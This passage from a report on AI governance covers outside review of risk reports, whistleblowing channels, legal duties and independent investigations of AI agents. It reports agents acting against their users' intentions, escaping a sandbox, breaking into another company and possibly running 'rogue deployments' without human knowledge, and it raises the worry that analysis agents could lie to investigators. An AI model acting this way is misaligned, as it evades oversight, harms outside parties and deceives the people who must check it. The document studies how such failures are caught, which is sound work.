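Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of that review but did not, although METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had changed its training. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove only confidential information.

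Anthropic's policy now gives outside reviewers better terms. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, redacted only where legally necessary. They have 30 days to comment and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. However, Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, so it could be that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument.

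These terms apply only when a review takes place. The Trust can request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, but had not done so by the time of the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The trustees may have been satisfied with what they read. But they get much of their information from Anthropic's own briefings, so they may not know which section most needs an outside check.

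### Channels that bypass the chain of command

An employee who thinks a risk report is wrong may not want to tell the manager who approved it. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The company promises to investigate and to protect the person who reported from retaliation.

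The board receives a quarterly update on all these reports, including those the company couldn't substantiate. This could help directors notice a pattern, since several unproven complaints about the same system may indicate a real problem. A revision Anthropic introduced internally in February 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is easier than making an accusation.

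The channel, however, covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy and is not a complete whistleblowing policy, as AIWI pointed out in its analysis of an earlier version. Anthropic lists two other internal channels, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for general safety suggestions. An engineer who sees something strange in a log but no broken rule would presumably have to use the forum or tell her manager.

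OpenAI published a broader policy on raising concerns in 2024 and has an anonymous hotline. Before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring. Those executives had the power to act, so another channel would have helped the employees only if it reached someone who could overrule the executives, such as the board.

A reporting channel that nobody uses is also hard to interpret. METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had complained about the pilot report or the documents it relied on, and the company replied that it had received no reports of breaches related to sabotage. That is mildly reassuring, but staff may also stay silent because they are afraid or don't know enough to complain.

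### When nobody knows enough to complain

Reporting channels work best when one person knows that something is wrong, and help much less when each person sees only a harmless-looking part of the problem. In the earlier example, each of the three teams saw one warning and put the chance of danger at 25%. If employees speak up only when they think danger is more likely than not, none of the three teams will use even a perfectly safe and anonymous channel.

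A company could ask staff to report every warning, however weak, and have one person read all the reports together. In that example, staff would report about 7,200 warnings across 10,000 models, and three-quarters of them would be false alarms about safe models. But each of the 288 models with three reports would have a 75% chance of being dangerous. The reader has to compare the reports, because someone who investigated each one separately might dismiss all three.

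Aviation has a system of this kind. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

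In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send accounts of unsafe situations to NASA, which removes the names and looks for patterns. People who report don't have to accuse anyone or show that an accident was likely. NASA can't punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within 10 days.

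An AI developer could invite reports of anything odd. Someone at OpenAI could then have reported the message board in May without first deciding whether it was a security incident. This would work only if the person reading the reports could open the relevant logs and had time to follow up on the reports.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

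The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes a safety evaluator but might not include an engineer who comes across evidence while training a model. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who has seen only part of the evidence may not meet that test.

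Other laws fill some of the gaps. California and New York protect employees in general who report suspected violations of the law, and New York also protects those who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is shareholder fraud, which could include knowingly false statements about risk. Anthropic has been a listed company since its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act.

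Employees on restricted projects may also fear that reporting a danger would reveal trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### METR's exercise with four companies

Outsiders can also look for problems without waiting for an employee to complain. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about their internal use and monitoring of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but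 couldn't make it hard to shut down.

METR could compare evidence that no single company had. It collected 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An outsider who sees similar incidents at several companies has reason to suspect a common cause, whereas an employee who sees only one might think it a quirk of one model.

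The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices.

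Any company could also have left the exercise without METR announcing it. Suppose 20 developers join such an exercise and five have serious monitoring failures. Three of those five withdraw, along with one of the others. If METR announced the withdrawals, readers would know that a developer that withdrew had a 75% chance of a serious failure. If it did not, the four would look the same as developers that had never joined. If there were 20 of those, and five also had serious failures, the chance for a developer in the combined group of 24 would be only 33%.

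METR offered companies the option of leaving the pilot unnoticed to get them to take part, and without it there might have been no report at all. Once such assessments are routine, there will be less reason to offer this option.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate its agents' behaviour. They spent six days on site over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in detail.

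| Subject | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Nearly all data from before 7 July; the events of May and late July |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which carried out about 5% of the activity | The main model involved |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| People | Conversations with nine researchers | A mandate to examine OpenAI's own investigation |
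| Publication | The right to describe the scope and terms | Control over non-public information |

The agreement listed seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test they were taking. None covered which employees had noticed the earlier warnings or whom they had told. The effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes were also out of scope. Investigators could therefore explain what the agents did without establishing why the company failed to stop them.

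OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just broken into another company, but the investigators could not rerun the model under different conditions to see whether it would have done something worse.

OpenAI also gave METR more access than it had first agreed to. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice. When the team pointed out that the original set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one. METR did not take payment for the work, though it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. METR praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and said the exercise set an excellent precedent.

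There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR didn't catch them lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. It also admitted that some of its choices in writing the report reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting investigators after serious incidents.

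METR now wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts quickly.

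Even this list is mainly about explaining a model's behaviour. To find out how a warning got lost, investigators would also need internal messages, alert records and the authority to ask who received them. After Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents, members of Congress asked the company, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen anomalous activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. They noted that the company's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed the question about anomalous activity. Individual members can't compel an answer by letter, though a congressional committee could do so with a subpoena.

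### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating how knowledge is divided within a company. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories must make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assurance, which means telling the board or another suitable independent body whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. The Code requires external assurance only where appropriate.

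Signatories must also give the people responsible for managing severe risks suitable resources, including access to information. A company that kept its reviewers from seeing important monitoring logs would have trouble justifying this under the Code. But the company is the first to judge what access is suitable, and a regulator may never learn that the logs exist.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. The law doesn't specify which team must share what with whom, so it affects information partitions mainly through what a company says in its framework. A company could face a penalty if it promises its reviewers access to all test results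 and then withholds some, but it can limit its obligations by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California generally allows 15 days for such reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

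| Rule | Main requirement | Effect on divisions inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assurance to the board or another independent body | Direct: covers responsibilities and access to information |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports and an anonymous channel | Partly direct: staff reports must reach directors; otherwise depends on the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Mostly indirect: a short deadline favours companies that share information quickly |
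| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |

The Illinois audits could reveal a partition if auditors trace test results and alerts through the company. If they only check that the required documents exist, they will probably miss it, for the same reason that an internal audit of governance alone would.

Some deadlines for reporting incidents run from discovery, as California's 15-day deadline does, but it can be unclear when a developer has discovered an incident if its employees each know only part of what happened. If one team knows that agents escaped a sandbox and another knows that someone has attacked an outside company, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when somebody connected the two.

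An American appeals court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The court held that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by dividing up the information. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge, especially to prove that a company intended to break the law. Whether the principle applies to an AI developer's reporting deadline is unsettled.
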